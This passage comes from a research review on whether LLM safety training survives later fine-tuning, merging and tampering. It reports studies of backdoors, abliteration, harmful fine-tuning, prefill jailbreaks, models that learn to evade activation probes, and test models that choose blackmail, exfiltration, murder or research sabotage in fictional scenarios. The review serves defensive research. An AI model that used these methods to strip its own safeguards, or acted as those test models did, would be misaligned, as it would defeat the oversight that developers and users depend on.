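Exposure to refusal language alone doesn't seem to explain the protection, because the text about norms contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave little consistent benefit. Synthetic educational text gave partial protection, which is harder to explain. The distance the weights moved doesn't explain the difference either, since in one run DPO moved them almost equally far in the web and safety copies.

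The safety copy also refused more harmless requests than the web copy, and a classifier found little difference in how harmful the two copies' outputs were. The lasting effect was a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The effect also shrank as earlier pretraining increased. The same 500 million tokens gave an advantage of 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after four trillion. The researchers think the effect depends on the amount of safety text relative to earlier pretraining. In their experiments, useful amounts were roughly 0.1% to 1% of earlier pretraining, which would be 4 to 40 billion tokens for a model trained on four trillion. But at four trillion tokens the model refused almost everything on one benchmark, which also left less room for a difference.

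Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, instead spread safety training throughout pretraining. They inserted a short judgement, safe or unsafe, after roughly every hundred words of text, and later trained the model to judge its own answers in the same way. A comparison model learned this habit only in post-training. Both models still refused harmful requests after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Fine-tuning on harmful examples soon removed the habit from the comparison model, but it lasted in the model trained with judgements from pretraining onward.

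This comparison doesn't isolate timing, because the model that started in pretraining also received far more training in the behaviour. The test also assumed that the developer controlled the fine-tuning service, and so could add a few of the original safety examples to the customer's data and prompt the model to begin each answer with a judgement. Without those two measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after fine-tuning on mathematics and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The behaviour was therefore durable only while the developer helped to maintain it, which a developer can't do once the weights are public.

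### Washing out alignment training

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested durability on a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Other researchers had trained it on answers that reflected a philosophy of impermanence, with the aim of making it less self-interested. The test of this training was how often the model chose murder or exfiltration (smuggling information out) in fictional scenarios.

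The original researchers had released two versions, one trained only with SFT on the philosophical answers and one that also went through midtraining before SFT, which here means training on synthetic documents about the philosophy. de la Fuente and Conmy gave both versions further SFT on ordinary questions, with answers written by Qwen itself.

At the worst point, the SFT-only version had lost 88% of its improvement over the original Qwen, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. Meanwhile, their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, recovered from the drop caused by alignment training, so a developer monitoring only general ability would have thought the extra training was going well.

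The difference between 88% and 39% is large, but it comes from one run of each version, and the versions differed in more than timing. The midtrained one had received more training on the philosophy in total. It also started with a lower rate of misaligned behaviour in a separate evaluation, 4.3% compared with 12.3%. If the original Qwen wrote the answers used in the later training, copying them could also have pulled a model back towards its original behaviour, even though the questions had nothing to do with murder or exfiltration.

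The same kind of data had a very different effect when the researchers mixed it in from the start. They trained Qwen on about 10,000 philosophical answers and 3,000 of its own ordinary answers, shuffled together.

| Training | GPQA | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Philosophical answers only | 48% | about 2–3% |
| Qwen's own answers mixed in from the start | 69% | 4% |
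| Qwen's own answers added afterwards | 71% | 41% |

Mixing in Qwen's own answers preserved both its general ability and the new behaviour, but adding them afterwards removed nearly all of the behaviour. The last row comes from a separate series of runs, so the sizes aren't exactly comparable, but the difference is too large for this to matter much. De la Fuente and Conmy also report that behaviour learned from mixed data survived later training better than behaviour learned from alignment SFT alone. They call the detailed comparisons behind this suggestive, since most have only one run.

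### Fifteen backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Researchers build backdoors to test whether safety methods can remove hidden misbehaviour. In another 2026 experiment, researchers trained 15 backdoors into a Llama model with eight billion weights. One made the model mention cats when the trigger appeared. The researchers then tried to remove each backdoor with unrelated SFT, mainly on answers that another model had written in the style of a pirate.

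The pirate training reduced backdoors installed with full-parameter training by only about 25% on average before it lowered the model's mathematics score by 10%. Backdoors installed with LoRA were much easier to remove, especially when the pirate training continued to adjust the same LoRA weights. A larger LoRA correction made them more durable, approaching the full-parameter result. The pirate training removed backdoors that existed only as a fixed instruction in the prompt, with little effect on the mathematics score.

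This is direct evidence that how a behaviour is written into the weights can affect its durability, because the behaviours and the later training were the same. The effect may not hold for every behaviour, since de la Fuente and Conmy's philosophical behaviour survived later training about equally well whether they installed it with full-parameter training or LoRA. Both studies found that a behaviour erodes faster when later training continues on the same LoRA weights.

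Backdoors may survive partly because the pirate data contains no triggers. A feature that responds only to the trigger would be inactive during the later training, like the specialized features in the linear network. This can't be a complete explanation, because some of the 15 backdoors resisted removal even after LoRA, while others were fragile even after full-parameter training.

Recent learning isn't always fragile, either. When the researchers trained the same Llama model on the answers to MMLU and then gave it the pirate training, it forgot very little. Beyond a certain point, training the backdoors for longer didn't make them more durable, although the researchers had earlier found that it did in a larger Llama model.

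### Alignment documents before reinforcement learning

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tested whether the effects of midtraining on documents survive RL. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, the company's description of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems acting well. A large set of this material reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

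To test persistence, the researchers prepared four versions of a small Claude model. The first had only general SFT, and the second had the constitution documents followed by the same SFT. The other two had the documents followed by better SFT data, one on harmlessness and the other on the model's values. All four then went through the same RL. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, the versions that were more aligned before RL stayed more aligned throughout it.

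However, the RL rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The result is good evidence that the documents add something that later safety training doesn't make redundant, but weak evidence that their effect would survive a long period of RL on programming or mathematics. The design also can't show whether the effect of documents lasts longer than that of SFT examples, because none of the four versions had the better SFT data without the documents.

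### Seeing the same solutions again and again

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) tested the effect of repetition, with the same timing for all models. Some popular recipes teach a model to reason by training it many times on a thousand or fewer worked solutions. Sheikh used SFT to train LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, so the training text taught the model almost nothing new.

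One adapter was trained on 579 solutions, about eight times each. A second was trained on 4,480 different solutions, once each, for the same number of updates. A third was trained on the same problems as the first, just as often, but with a different correct solution each time. The table gives each adapter's accuracy on 221 other mathematics problems before and after three kinds of unrelated training. The second and third kinds of unrelated training used three times the learning rate of the first.

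| Training text | Before | One pass of ordinary instructions | Short, harsher instruction training | Short training on bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions, repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Different solutions, once each | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Same problems, fresh solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

This is one of the best-controlled comparisons in the field, because the starting model, algorithm, number of updates and initial scores were the same or nearly the same for all three adapters. One adapter still lost much of its accuracy, while the other two lost almost none. The third adapter's result rules out the small number of problems as the cause, which leaves repetition of the same text as the explanation.

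The damage recurred in further runs and on other models, but its size varied widely. Under the harsher instruction training, the extra loss from repetition ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across runs. Three passes over the solutions did not clearly harm the nine-billion-parameter model, but did harm other models in some tests. Repetition could therefore confound any comparison between a method that trains for many epochs on a small dataset and one that trains once on a large dataset.

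Sheikh suspected that repetition had made the model too certain of its most likely next tokens. Repetition did increase that certainty. But the harsher training did not harm another adapter that had become three-quarters as certain without repeated text, so certainty alone probably doesn't explain the fragility.

The lost ability was also easy to restore. After the harsher instruction training, one update on new mathematics solutions raised accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap with the second adapter. Twenty updates on non-mathematical reasoning worked equally well. The later training had evidently disrupted the habit of reasoning at length but left the mathematical knowledge in place. This is less surprising with LoRA, which never changes the original weights.

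Using fresh solutions prevented the damage, and so did mixing the original solutions into a gentler form of the later training, at 6.25% of each batch. The second method requires the original data, which someone adapting a published model may not have.

### Do models drift back towards pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that alignment is fragile because pretraining uses far more data than safety training. When a model is trained further, they argue, it tends to keep what it learned from the larger dataset and lose what it learned from the smaller one, a tendency they call elasticity.

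Their theory treats a language model as a program that compresses its training data. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so better prediction means better compression. If D is the size of a dataset and Δ is how much worse the model fits it after a small disturbance, the theory predicts roughly

D(pretraining) × Δ(pretraining) = D(alignment) × Δ(alignment).

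If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times the size of the alignment dataset, the fit to the alignment data should worsen about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

In one experiment, researchers saved checkpoints during SFT and trained each on responses from another. In all 27 comparisons, the loss was lower when a later checkpoint trained on an earlier one's responses than when the earlier checkpoint trained on the later one's. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 versus 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the responses are, so this is weak evidence that models tend to return to their earlier states.

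In a second, more persuasive experiment, researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a good behaviour, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 examples of its opposite. Models with more of the good training showed more of the good behaviour at first, but lost it faster and ended with less of it. They had more to lose, but that can't explain why they ended below the others. Larger models and models with more pretraining also lost the behaviour faster at first.

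However, the second stage trained the models directly toward the opposite behaviour, so it doesn't show that they would drift there under neutral training. Guo and colleagues found the reverse pattern with harmless fine-tuning, where the copy of Llama with more safety examples kept more of its refusal. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the proof assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and that they didn't test elasticity through a full cycle of pretraining and alignment.

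The theory also doesn't account for order, because it describes a model trained on all the datasets together. Lu and colleagues gave two models the same text in the same amounts and found a difference of 15 points depending on which text came last. In Sheikh's experiment, the models went through the same number of updates but differed greatly because one was trained on the same solutions repeatedly. The relative size of the datasets can't explain either result.

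A looser version of the idea, that later training tends to return a model to its earlier behaviour, fits more of the evidence. Qwen's misaligned behaviour rose back towards its original rate during ordinary SFT, and a fixed amount of safety text helped less when more pretraining came before it. Kutasov and colleagues similarly suggest that in situations safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what pretraining taught it about how AI systems behave. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

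## Merging models and subtracting weight differences

Merging can change a model's behaviour without new training because it reuses weight changes from earlier training. Public sites now host tens of thousands of merged models, according to *When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Very few studies train a merged model further, so there is much more evidence about how merging changes behaviour than about how long the changes last.

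### Adding and subtracting task vectors

A task vector is the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − starting weights.

A developer with several models fine-tuned from the same start can combine them using

merged weights = starting weights + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …,

where each τ is a task vector and each λ sets its strength. Averaging two fine-tuned models is the same as adding both task vectors at half strength. A negative λ subtracts a task vector, which should weaken whatever the fine-tuning taught.

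Suppose a model has two weights, which start at (1, 1). Fine-tune A moves them to (3, 1) and fine-tune B moves them to (1, 3), so the task vectors are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The table gives the outputs of two networks with these weights, one that adds them and one that multiplies them.

| Model | Weights | Output if the network adds | Output if it multiplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
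| Fine-tune A | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Fine-tune B | (1, 3) | 4 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| Start plus both vectors | (3, 3) | 6 | 9 |
| Start minus A's vector | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| Start minus both vectors | (−1, −1) | −2 | 1 |

In the network that adds, each task vector changes the output by 2 regardless of what else is in the merge. In the network that multiplies, adding either vector alone also raises the output by 2, but adding both raises it by 8, and subtracting both leaves it unchanged.

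Adding or subtracting weight differences only approximately adds or subtracts their effects, because language models multiply by one set of weights after another. The approximation is best for small changes. If two weights start at 1 and change by δ₁ and δ₂, their product is 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₁δ₂, and only the last term departs from simple addition. If both changes are 0.1, that term is 0.01, while δ₁ + δ₂ is 0.2. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, which helps explain how a merged model can gain or lose a skill without training on examples of it.

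The direction of the weight change matters as well as its size. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) found that subtracting a task vector could make an image classifier forget one task while staying accurate on another, but subtracting a random vector of the same size could not. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves that subtracting a task vector hardly affects other tasks if fine-tuning changed the weights little and the other tasks' vectors are nearly at right angles to the subtracted one.

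Real task vectors often overlap with things the developer wants to keep. In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) made an image classifier forget groups of five related classes. Plain subtraction cut accuracy on those classes to 2.3%, but test accuracy fell to 72.8%, compared with 80.5% for a model retrained without those classes. A version that avoided directions shared with the other classes cut accuracy on the forgotten classes to 0.1% and left test accuracy at 79.3%.

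Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found the same problem in a language model. Among the 30 weights that subtraction changed most, most of the changes also pushed the model towards forgetting material it was supposed to keep. This overlap differs from weight to weight, so shrinking the whole task vector doesn't solve the problem. They instead multiply each weight's change by |f|/(|f| + |r|), where f and r are the slopes of the loss on the forget set and the retain set. For example, if f is 3 and r is 1, the weight gets 75% of its original change.

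A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), seems too optimistic about plain subtraction. It describes subtraction as a surgical way to remove harmful behaviour that leaves a model's core language skills intact, but *NegMerge* (2024) found the result very sensitive to the settings of the fine-tune that produced the task vector, and *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) warns that damage builds up when a developer subtracts one vector after another.

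### Does safety from merging survive another fine-tune?

Merging can restore safety that fine-tuning has damaged. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only the damaged layers with the same layers of a safer model. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) merges the models from before and after fine-tuning. Both papers measured safety just after the merge, so they don't show whether the repaired models would lose it again in the next fine-tune.

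Merging can also make a model less safe. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) averaged each of two chat models with its own base model, in varying proportions. As the base model's share grew, safety on a test of toxic text fell towards the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. These measurements, too, come from just after the merge.

The nearest thing to a durability test is a study that strengthened safety which was already there. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with DPO on 22,500 or 65,600 preference examples, until the attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. They took the resulting task vector Δ, split it into independent directions, and added the strongest ones a second time:

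new weights = starting weights + Δ + α × (strongest directions of Δ).

For the main Llama model, they used the six strongest directions in each weight matrix and an α of 1.25, which made the change along those directions 2.25 times as large. They then fine-tuned the ordinary and strengthened versions in the same way. The table gives the ASR after this fine-tuning, first for the ordinary version and then for the strengthened one.

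| Model and number of DPO examples | School mathematics | Ordinary instructions | Identity-shifting attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 22,500 | 47% / 13% | 69% / 56% | 69% / 81% |
| Llama, 65,600 | 11% / 0% | 32% / 9% | 84% / 42% |
| Mistral, 22,500 | 12% / 10% | 80% / 77% | 48% / 16% |
| Mistral, 65,600 | 22% / 10% | 69% / 66% | 37% / 3% |

Strengthening helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In the main Llama model, it also reduced the rate from 63% to 9% after training on openly harmful examples. Some gains are too small to trust. The researchers tested 100 harmful requests, so the three-point gains on Mistral could easily be chance. The table also gives 47% and 11% for the two ordinary Llama models after mathematics training, but the paper reports 33% and 15% elsewhere for what appear to be the same models.

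The advantage shrank under heavier training. Perin and colleagues trained for longer and at higher learning rates on another set of ordinary instructions, then compared the most helpful version of each model. The rates were 60% without strengthening and 33% with it. At the highest learning rate on mathematics, strengthening gave no benefit. Setting α too high also made the models write nonsense, and the highest usable value for one of the Mistral models was only 0.5.

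All the DPO models began with an ASR of 0%, and strengthening kept it similarly low. The models were therefore matched on behaviour, but they probably had different safety margins. Perin and colleagues mapped how the ASR changed as they shifted the weights, and found that the ordinary model was in a narrow safe region and the strengthened one was in a wider, flatter one.

More DPO might have widened the margin just as well. The study doesn't compare the strengthened model with one trained further until it had moved as far, so its results don't show that weight arithmetic is more durable than training. No study seems to have made one model safe by merging and another equally safe by training, then fine-tuned both.

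It is also unclear how much of the method's effect is specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) found that the directions in weight space that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. Perin and colleagues found that six directions may be enough to make a model refuse, but those directions may not be specific to refusal.

### Does subtracted knowledge return faster?

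Answering this would require running the same relearning attack on two models from which the same material had been removed equally well, one by subtraction and one by training. No published study seems to have made this comparison.

Subtraction may remove too little of a behaviour to show whether the removal lasts. *MUSE* (2024) tested unlearning on a model that had memorized news articles. After subtraction, the model still scored 57.2 for word-for-word memory. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the original model's score on the same benchmark as 58.4, so subtraction had left almost nothing to relearn. Training with NPO reduced the score to 2.5, but an unrelated benign fine-tune then raised it to 57.3.

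The problem may be that *MUSE* obtained its task vector by further training a model that already knew the articles. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Past*, argue that such a vector is a poor estimate of how the text originally changed the model. They instead fine-tune a checkpoint saved before the model had seen the text, and subtract the resulting vector from the final model. This worked better, even with checkpoints from hundreds of billions of tokens earlier, but their tests measure whether the model forgets the text, not how easily it relearns it.

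The closest comparison between subtraction and training comes from *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which removed facts from three models and then tried to recover them without further training. One recovery method was quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.43 to 0.41, rounding to one decimal place gives 0.4 either way and erases the change. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the relative fall in accuracy on direct questions, and the second is the share of forgotten answers that returned after rounding.

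| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72% / 86% | 29% / 80% | 18% / 78% |
| NPO | 72% / 82% | 28% / 82% | 59% / 87% |
| RMU | 22% / 59% | 18% / 28% | 51% / 18% |
| Subtraction | 59% / 39% | 61% / 66% | 69% / 57% |

Subtraction withstood rounding better than gradient ascent and NPO on all three models, and on the two Qwen models it had also removed more than either. RMU withstood rounding even better on the Qwen models, though it had removed less than subtraction. Subtraction probably did better than NPO because it changed the weights more. Larger changes are a weak reason to expect slower relearning, since, as *Distance Is Not Enough* points out, the size of a change doesn't show where in the weights it was made.

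One study did run a relearning attack after a simple form of merging. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained a LoRA correction to remove deceptive behaviour, then added it permanently to the model's weights, which leaves the model's initial behaviour essentially unchanged. With the correction still separate, training on ten examples of deception restored the behaviour. After the merge, the model was deceptive in only about 2–3% of cases after ten examples, but in 88% after 25. Merging therefore delayed relearning slightly, possibly because the attacker could no longer train the correction itself and had to add a new LoRA.

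That study merged a trained correction into its own model and did not subtract anything. The strongest evidence that merging can slow relearning still comes from UNDO, Lee and colleagues' method, which damages a model by merging its weights with random ones in a weighted average. But UNDO also relies on distillation, so its results can't be credited to weight arithmetic alone. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeats a similar merge many times to make the weights resemble those of an untrained network.

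### Can safety be restored after a merge with an unsafe model?

Ma and colleagues built 120 merged models from three chat models, using four merging formulas, five strengths, and either a mathematics model or an abliterated model as the donor. The donor and the starting model affected attack success rates much more than the formula did. Average rates for the four formulas were within 3.5 points of one another.

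The researchers then tried to prevent the damage from unsafe donors. They subtracted an abliterated model's weights from the original's to find the main directions of difference, and removed those directions from the donor's task vector before merging. The table gives the ASR for the original model, the plain merge and the corrected merge, on direct requests and under an automated jailbreak.

| Model and donor | Direct requests | Jailbreak |
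|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, abliterated donor | 20% → 46% → 18% | 48% → 54% → 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, abliterated donor | 17% → 31% → 18% | 22% → 34% → 16% |
| Mistral-7B, abliterated donor | 48% → 59% → 48% | 50% → 68% → 66% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, donor trained with SFT and DPO to comply | 20% → 47% → 45% | 48% → 62% → 60% |

The two Qwen merges complied with 46% and 47% of direct requests, but the correction worked completely on one and hardly at all on the other. This is good evidence that how the donor lost its refusals can affect how well a particular repair works, even when the merged models are equally unsafe.

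The success with abliterated donors is less impressive because the method found its directions from the same kind of abliteration. About 99% of the squared size of the donor's task vector lay in those directions, so removing them left a vector less than a tenth as long, which is close to not merging the donor at all. For the trained donor, this overlap was 0.1%, so the correction left its task vector almost unchanged. In a wider survey of six public abliterated models, the correction was only partial when the overlap was 32%.

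Mistral's result under the jailbreak is also unexplained. Ma and colleagues attribute it to weakness in the original Mistral, but that model complied with 50% of requests, while the corrected merge complied with 66%. With only 50 test requests, the difference could be due to chance.

Correcting a task vector before merging also differs from repairing a finished model. Ma and colleagues gave none of the merged models further training, so their results don't show how long the restored safety would last or how much safety training the uncorrected merges would need. A little safety training might be enough to repair the merge with the trained donor, as it was for the models in *Safety at One Shot* after harmful SFT.

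## Whether resistance to one test carries over to another

Ma and colleagues' correction worked on one unsafe merge and failed on another that was just as unsafe. Safeguards are similarly uneven, and a model that keeps its refusals under one attack may lose them under another. Most of the evidence suggests that durability is not a single property, although results on different tests aren't completely independent. A developer therefore can't reliably rank methods using only the cheapest test.

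### Explaining before refusing

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different style of refusal would make abliteration harder. They suspected that stock refusal phrases produce a concentrated signal in the activations, which an attacker can easily find and remove.

The researchers had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful requests. Each one gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then explains the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three chat models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary instructions. They then removed the refusal direction from the original and retrained versions, computing it separately for each.

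| Model | Refusal rate, original version | Refusal rate, extended refusals | Coherent answers after removal, extended refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 21% | 100% → 93% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93% → 15% | 100% → 91% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% → 14% | 100% → 97% | 96% |

Refusal rates fell by nearly 80 points in the original models and by at most nine in the retrained ones. But all the retrained models gave some incoherent answers after the edit, while the original models stayed fully coherent. Two of the retrained models also lost about five points on MMLU. Abu Shairah and colleagues see this damage as a sign that extended refusals spread the refusal signal over more of the model, so that removing it disturbs other abilities. The damage may also inflate the refusal rates, because the judge could have counted incoherent answers as safe. If it did so for every incoherent answer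 from Llama, the model's true rate would be about 82%, which is still four times the original version's.

Their other evidence for a spread-out signal is weaker. They measured the distance between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and found that the edit shrank it less in the retrained models. They argue that this is why those models could still refuse. But after the edit, the retrained Llama had a smaller distance than the original (61 versus 83) and still refused far more requests (93% versus 21%).

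Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, made models resistant to removal of the refusal direction by doing nearly the opposite. They trained models to make harmful and harmless requests overlap along that direction, while still refusing the harmful ones. In a small Llama model, the squared distance between the averages for the two kinds of request fell from 5.06 to 0.05. After the direction was removed, the model scored 0.03 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.54 for the untreated version.

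Both results fit a simpler explanation, which is that direction removal works when refusal depends only on the direction the attacker computes. It can fail because refusal also depends on other directions, or because the attacker's calculation no longer finds a useful one.

The extended-refusal experiment also lacks an important control. The retrained models had more than 4,000 extra safety examples and the original models had none, so some of the benefit could come from the additional training. A third version, trained on short refusals to the same requests, would show how much the style of refusal matters.

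*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) gives the idea some support. It found that models with a narrow refusal style were vulnerable, including one that had refused the most harmful requests before the edit. As described earlier, refusals in natural wording also survived harmless fine-tuning somewhat better than stock phrases did, so richer refusals might help on both tests. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test this by fine-tuning their models further.

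### Resisting direction removal but not fine-tuning

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* ran both tests. The researchers repaired an abliterated Llama 3 8B by training it against probes, which are classifiers of its activations. When the probes stayed fixed, the model learned to evade them and kept complying. The researchers therefore kept updating the probes as the model changed, and their most effective version used 16 probes at once.

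The table compares that version with the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, which has Meta's conventional safety training. It shows harmfulness before and after each attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Conventional safety training | Probe-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of the refusal direction | 0.09 → 0.76 | 0.13 → 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations | 0.11 → 0.12 | 0.09 → 0.83 |
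| Fine-tuning on 400 conversations, 20% harmful | 0.11 → 0.86 | 0.09 → 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning on 400 conversations, all harmful | 0.11 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.75 |

The ranking reverses between the first two rows. Probe-guided training protected the model almost completely from direction removal, probably because the model's safety hardly depended on refusing. But training on 400 harmless conversations undid that safety, while hardly affecting the conventional model. Both models became unsafe after training on mixtures that included harmful data. Oddly, the probe-guided model was more harmful after training on harmless conversations alone than after training on any of the mixtures.

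The researchers suggest that the new safety was a small update to an abliterated model, and that later training easily overrode it. They didn't test this, but it points to a serious confounder. The conventional model had never lost Meta's extensive safety training, whereas the probe-guided one started without refusal and was trained only briefly. They also had a DPO-trained version of the same abliterated model, and giving it the same 400 conversations would have been a fairer comparison of methods.

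The conventional model's stability may not carry over to other kinds of training, either. The researchers attacked it with LoRA, but in Guo and colleagues' experiment, full-parameter training on 100 harmless examples made a similar Llama model unsafe.

The DPO version's ranking changed even between two jailbreaks, much as the methods' rankings did in Guan and colleagues' study. When the attacker supplied the beginning of a compliant answer, DPO had a harmfulness score of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for conventional training and 0.07 for probe-guided training. When the attacker instead added an optimized string of text to the request, DPO had the lowest score, at 0.03. I would not read much into that last figure, because the same jailbreak made the abliterated starting model less harmful than it was when asked directly (0.34 compared with 0.76). The added text may have confused the models.

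Brugere and colleagues found a similar lack of carry-over in a small Llama model with seven different safeguards. Under the most effective form of direction removal, harmfulness ranged from 0.004 to 0.70, compared with 0.83 for the untreated model. The 0.004 came from a model that had started refusing everything. After a short fine-tune on harmful data, all seven scored between 0.71 and 0.79, and four scored above the untreated model's 0.73. A weaker fine-tune might have shown differences between the safeguards, but these results give no sign that resistance to direction removal helped against fine-tuning.

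### Safeguards built to withstand fine-tuning

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, looked for carry-over in the other direction. Their main tests covered two safeguards, TAR and SEAM. TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and trains the model to keep preferring refusals after them.

SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Let g and h be the gradients of the loss on harmless and harmful text. A small training step of size η on harmful text changes the loss on harmless text by about

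−η g · h.

SEAM trains the model until the two gradients point in opposing directions. Their dot product g · h is then negative, so learning from harmful text makes the model worse at everything else.

Kuo and colleagues attacked these models without any training, by removing the refusal direction, supplying the beginning of a compliant answer, or both. They report that these attacks raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96% across three benchmarks and several models. The table gives the range over the three benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

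| Safeguard | No attack | Compliant opening | Direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 5–13% | 10–20% | 85–97% |
| SEAM | 0–2% | 6–10% | 73–96% |
| TAR | 4–29% | 9–27% | 26–62% |

SEAM gave little protection against direction removal. TAR did better, but its figures are hard to interpret. On one benchmark, its success rate was already 29% without an attack, and the paper gives both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same direction-removal attack. TAR also lowered the model's MMLU score from 68% to 47%, so some of its apparent safety may come from the model being less capable.

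The counting method also favours the attacker, because a request counted as answered if any of dozens of versions of the edit worked on it. With a single version chosen in advance, the success rate on one benchmark was 58% for SEAM but 6% for TAR, barely above the 5% without an attack.

In a separate experiment, Kuo and colleagues added three more safeguards against fine-tuning (RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster) and ran both kinds of attack. They also tested their own method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates direction removal during training. These are the attack success rates for most of the models:

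| Safeguard | After fine-tuning with some harmful data | After direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

In this experiment, resistance to fine-tuning partly carried over to direction removal, but not the reverse. All five safeguards against fine-tuning lowered its success rate, but RepNoise and SEAM did so by only one and three points. These two had little resistance to begin with, so their weakness against direction removal is not mainly a failure to carry over. TAR and Vaccine resisted fine-tuning much better, and they also lowered the success rate of direction removal by 16 and 20 points. ART lowered the success rate of direction removal by 34 points but had no effect on fine-tuning.

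### What each method protects

Two safe models can rank differently under two attacks. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses whenever two internal signals add up to more than 1. Model A has one strong signal, and model B has two weaker ones.

| Model | Signals | Total | After the first signal is removed | After fine-tuning lowers the total by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 0 | 4 | 0 (complies) | 2 (refuses) |
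| B | 1.2 and 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 (refuses) | 0.4 (complies) |

Direction removal tests whether refusal depends on a single direction, while fine-tuning tests how far the total refusal signal can fall before the model complies. Extended refusals and ART reduce dependence on a single direction, and TAR is meant to make the total signal harder to lower. A model trained in either way would comply with 0% of the harmful requests in an ordinary test.

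Direction removal itself covers several tests, because attackers can estimate and remove directions in different ways. Brugere and colleagues compared seven safeguards, averaging results over eight models. Latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while an adversary disturbs its activations, ranked first under one variant of direction removal, with a harmfulness of 0.04, but fourth under another, with 0.51. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* found that a Qwen3 model lost no refusals after direction removal, but Glass and colleagues' edit removed most refusals from Qwen3-14B.

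Unlearning is usually tested by whether the model resists relearning, but this test doesn't cover attacks that leave the weights unchanged. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment in which removing certain directions from an unlearned model's activations raised its score on hazardous biology to 64.7%, about the same as the 64.4% it scored before unlearning.

### How many kinds of resistance are there?

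Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured how strongly different kinds of resistance correlate. They took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from which eight unlearning methods had removed hazardous biology knowledge, and attacked each in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and six changed the weights or activations. They recorded how much knowledge each attack recovered from each model.

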